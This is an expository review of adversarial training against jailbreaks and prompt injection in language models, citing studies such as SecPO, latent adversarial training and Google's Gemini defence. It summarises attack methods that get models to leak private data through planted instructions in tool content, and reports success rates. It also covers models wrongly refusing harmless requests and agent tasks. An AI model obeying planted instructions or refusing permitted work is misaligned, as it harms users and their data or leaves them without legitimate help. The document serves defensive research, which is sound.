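*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two functions. The first, f, turns text into activations, and the second, g, turns activations into probabilities for the next token. Training then works as follows:

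1. Take a prompt with one harmless and one harmful completion.
2. Calculate the activations f(x).
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation δ, with a limited ℓ₂ length, that pushes the model towards the harmful completion.
4. Update the weights so that g(f(x) + δ) favours the harmless completion.
5. Train on ordinary requests as well, so that the model stays useful.

Perturbing activations restores a size limit on the perturbations, but that limit no longer corresponds to a limit on what an attacker can type. Most perturbed activations match no real text, and many attack texts produce activations far outside the limit. So only experiments can show whether the training also protects against text attacks.

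Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed embeddings instead of words. They computed these attacks on a set of harmful requests and added a second loss on ordinary data to keep the model helpful. They report that the attack takes orders of magnitude less computation than a search over words, and that the resulting robustness can extend to attacks made of words.

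*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training on perturbed embeddings can help against word-level attacks. For a simplified, linear transformer, the bound on the error under these attacks shrinks as the perturbations used in training get larger. The proof covers only that simplified model, but the researchers also tested an improved training method on six real models against six jailbreak attacks.

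According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the MixAT method adds some word-level attacks to the embedding perturbations and takes about as long to run. The word-level attacks should help against attack texts that embedding perturbations don't reach.

The evidence is weaker for prompt injection. Chen and colleagues tried embedding perturbations while developing SecPO and did not find them effective. This was one trial, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A jailbreak may need only a small change to turn a refusal into an answer, whereas a planted instruction adds a whole new task, which a small perturbation of the existing text may not imitate.

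### Lost helpfulness and refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so developers have to measure helpfulness alongside robustness. Llama trained with SecPO averaged 47.5% on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, compared with 46.9% for the undefended model. Qwen averaged 89.1%, compared with 88.9%. Image classifiers lose much more performance from adversarial training. One reason for the difference may be that SecPO takes its desired responses from the undefended model, so training doesn't push the model to change its behaviour on clean inputs.

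Reward-based training did worse in Peng and colleagues' comparison. A judge gave each whole answer one score, based on whether it followed the planted instruction. Average helpfulness over seven tests fell from 88.1% to 83.1%, and the PISmith attack still succeeded 61.2% of the time. SecOPD kept the average at 88.1%, but it failed some maths problems that the undefended model had solved. Of the 46 such failures the researchers checked, only four came from bad reasoning, while in 20 the model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer.

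Training a model to ignore instructions can also make it better at handling text that contains them. When Chen and colleagues asked Meta-SecAlign to rewrite commands without obeying them, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

Unnecessary refusals are a greater danger in jailbreak training, because the label is a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes how refusals spread from harmful requests to harmless ones, and argues that a model has to learn to resolve ambiguous requests instead of only deciding whether to refuse. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* points out that a model that learns to open every reply to a harmful request with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests. Those tests don't show whether the model could correct itself if an answer had already started to go wrong.

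Commercial models may already have this problem. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 agent tasks without attacks, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0%, undefended Qwen 71.7% and GPT-5.5 83.3%. Chen and colleagues inspected the failures and attribute much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals. Opus completed only one task fewer than Qwen, though, and the comparison doesn't show which part of Opus's training or safeguards caused the refusals.

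### What developers report about deployed systems

Google DeepMind published the most detailed account. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they prepared training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and holds private information.
2. Run automated attacks to find planted texts that make the model leak the information.
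3. For each successful attack, add a warning to the model's input and generate a new response.
4. Use a separate classifier to keep only responses that do the user's task and ignore the planted text.
5. Train the model on the attacked conversations with these responses as labels, but without the warning.

They combined this with reinforcement learning, which needs no prepared responses. To test the result, they first reused 1,799 prompts with attacks made against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran the attack algorithms again, directly on Gemini 2.5. The goal was to leak a passport number through an email tool, which the training had covered, or a calendar tool, which it had not:

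| Attack | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The report gives the average reduction as about 47%, meaning 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues say that without the second test they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The table may overstate the benefit of the training, since the same three algorithms generated the attacks used in training. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability to follow instructions made some attacks easier.

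Google's researchers found no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. They call adversarial training "necessary but not sufficient", because nobody can list every possible attack and the protection against unknown ones can't be measured. Other safeguards helped a great deal. Adding a warning to Gemini 2.5's input that told it not to reveal private information cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%, but the warning would also block a user who wants to share that information.

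In OpenAI's *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used regenerated attacks to train GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source, in the order system, developer, user and tool. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. They report minimal loss of ability and better helpfulness on general safety tests, but warn that models can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut.

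GPT-5-Mini reached the top of OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection in agents, but that test was static. Meta-SecAlign's results show that a static score can be a poor guide to how a model handles new attacks. Chen and colleagues note that production-scale training recipes remain proprietary, including the one in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), so outsiders can't check how much of a commercial model's robustness comes from adversarial training.

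None of these developers claims to have solved prompt injection. Chen and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may defeat SecPO, and they have not yet extended it to models that reason at length before answering. In 1,838 agent tasks with planted instructions, 140 attacks on Qwen with SecPO succeeded. The agent also finished the user's task in 75 of those cases. Many of the planted requests looked necessary to the task.

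SecPO's developers also say that no method yet reliably makes a model follow instructions in outside material only when they fit the user's request. An attacker can avoid instructions and instead supply false information that leads the agent to a bad decision. Adversarial training needs the correct response as its label, but that response is hard to determine here because a careful person could be deceived in the same way.
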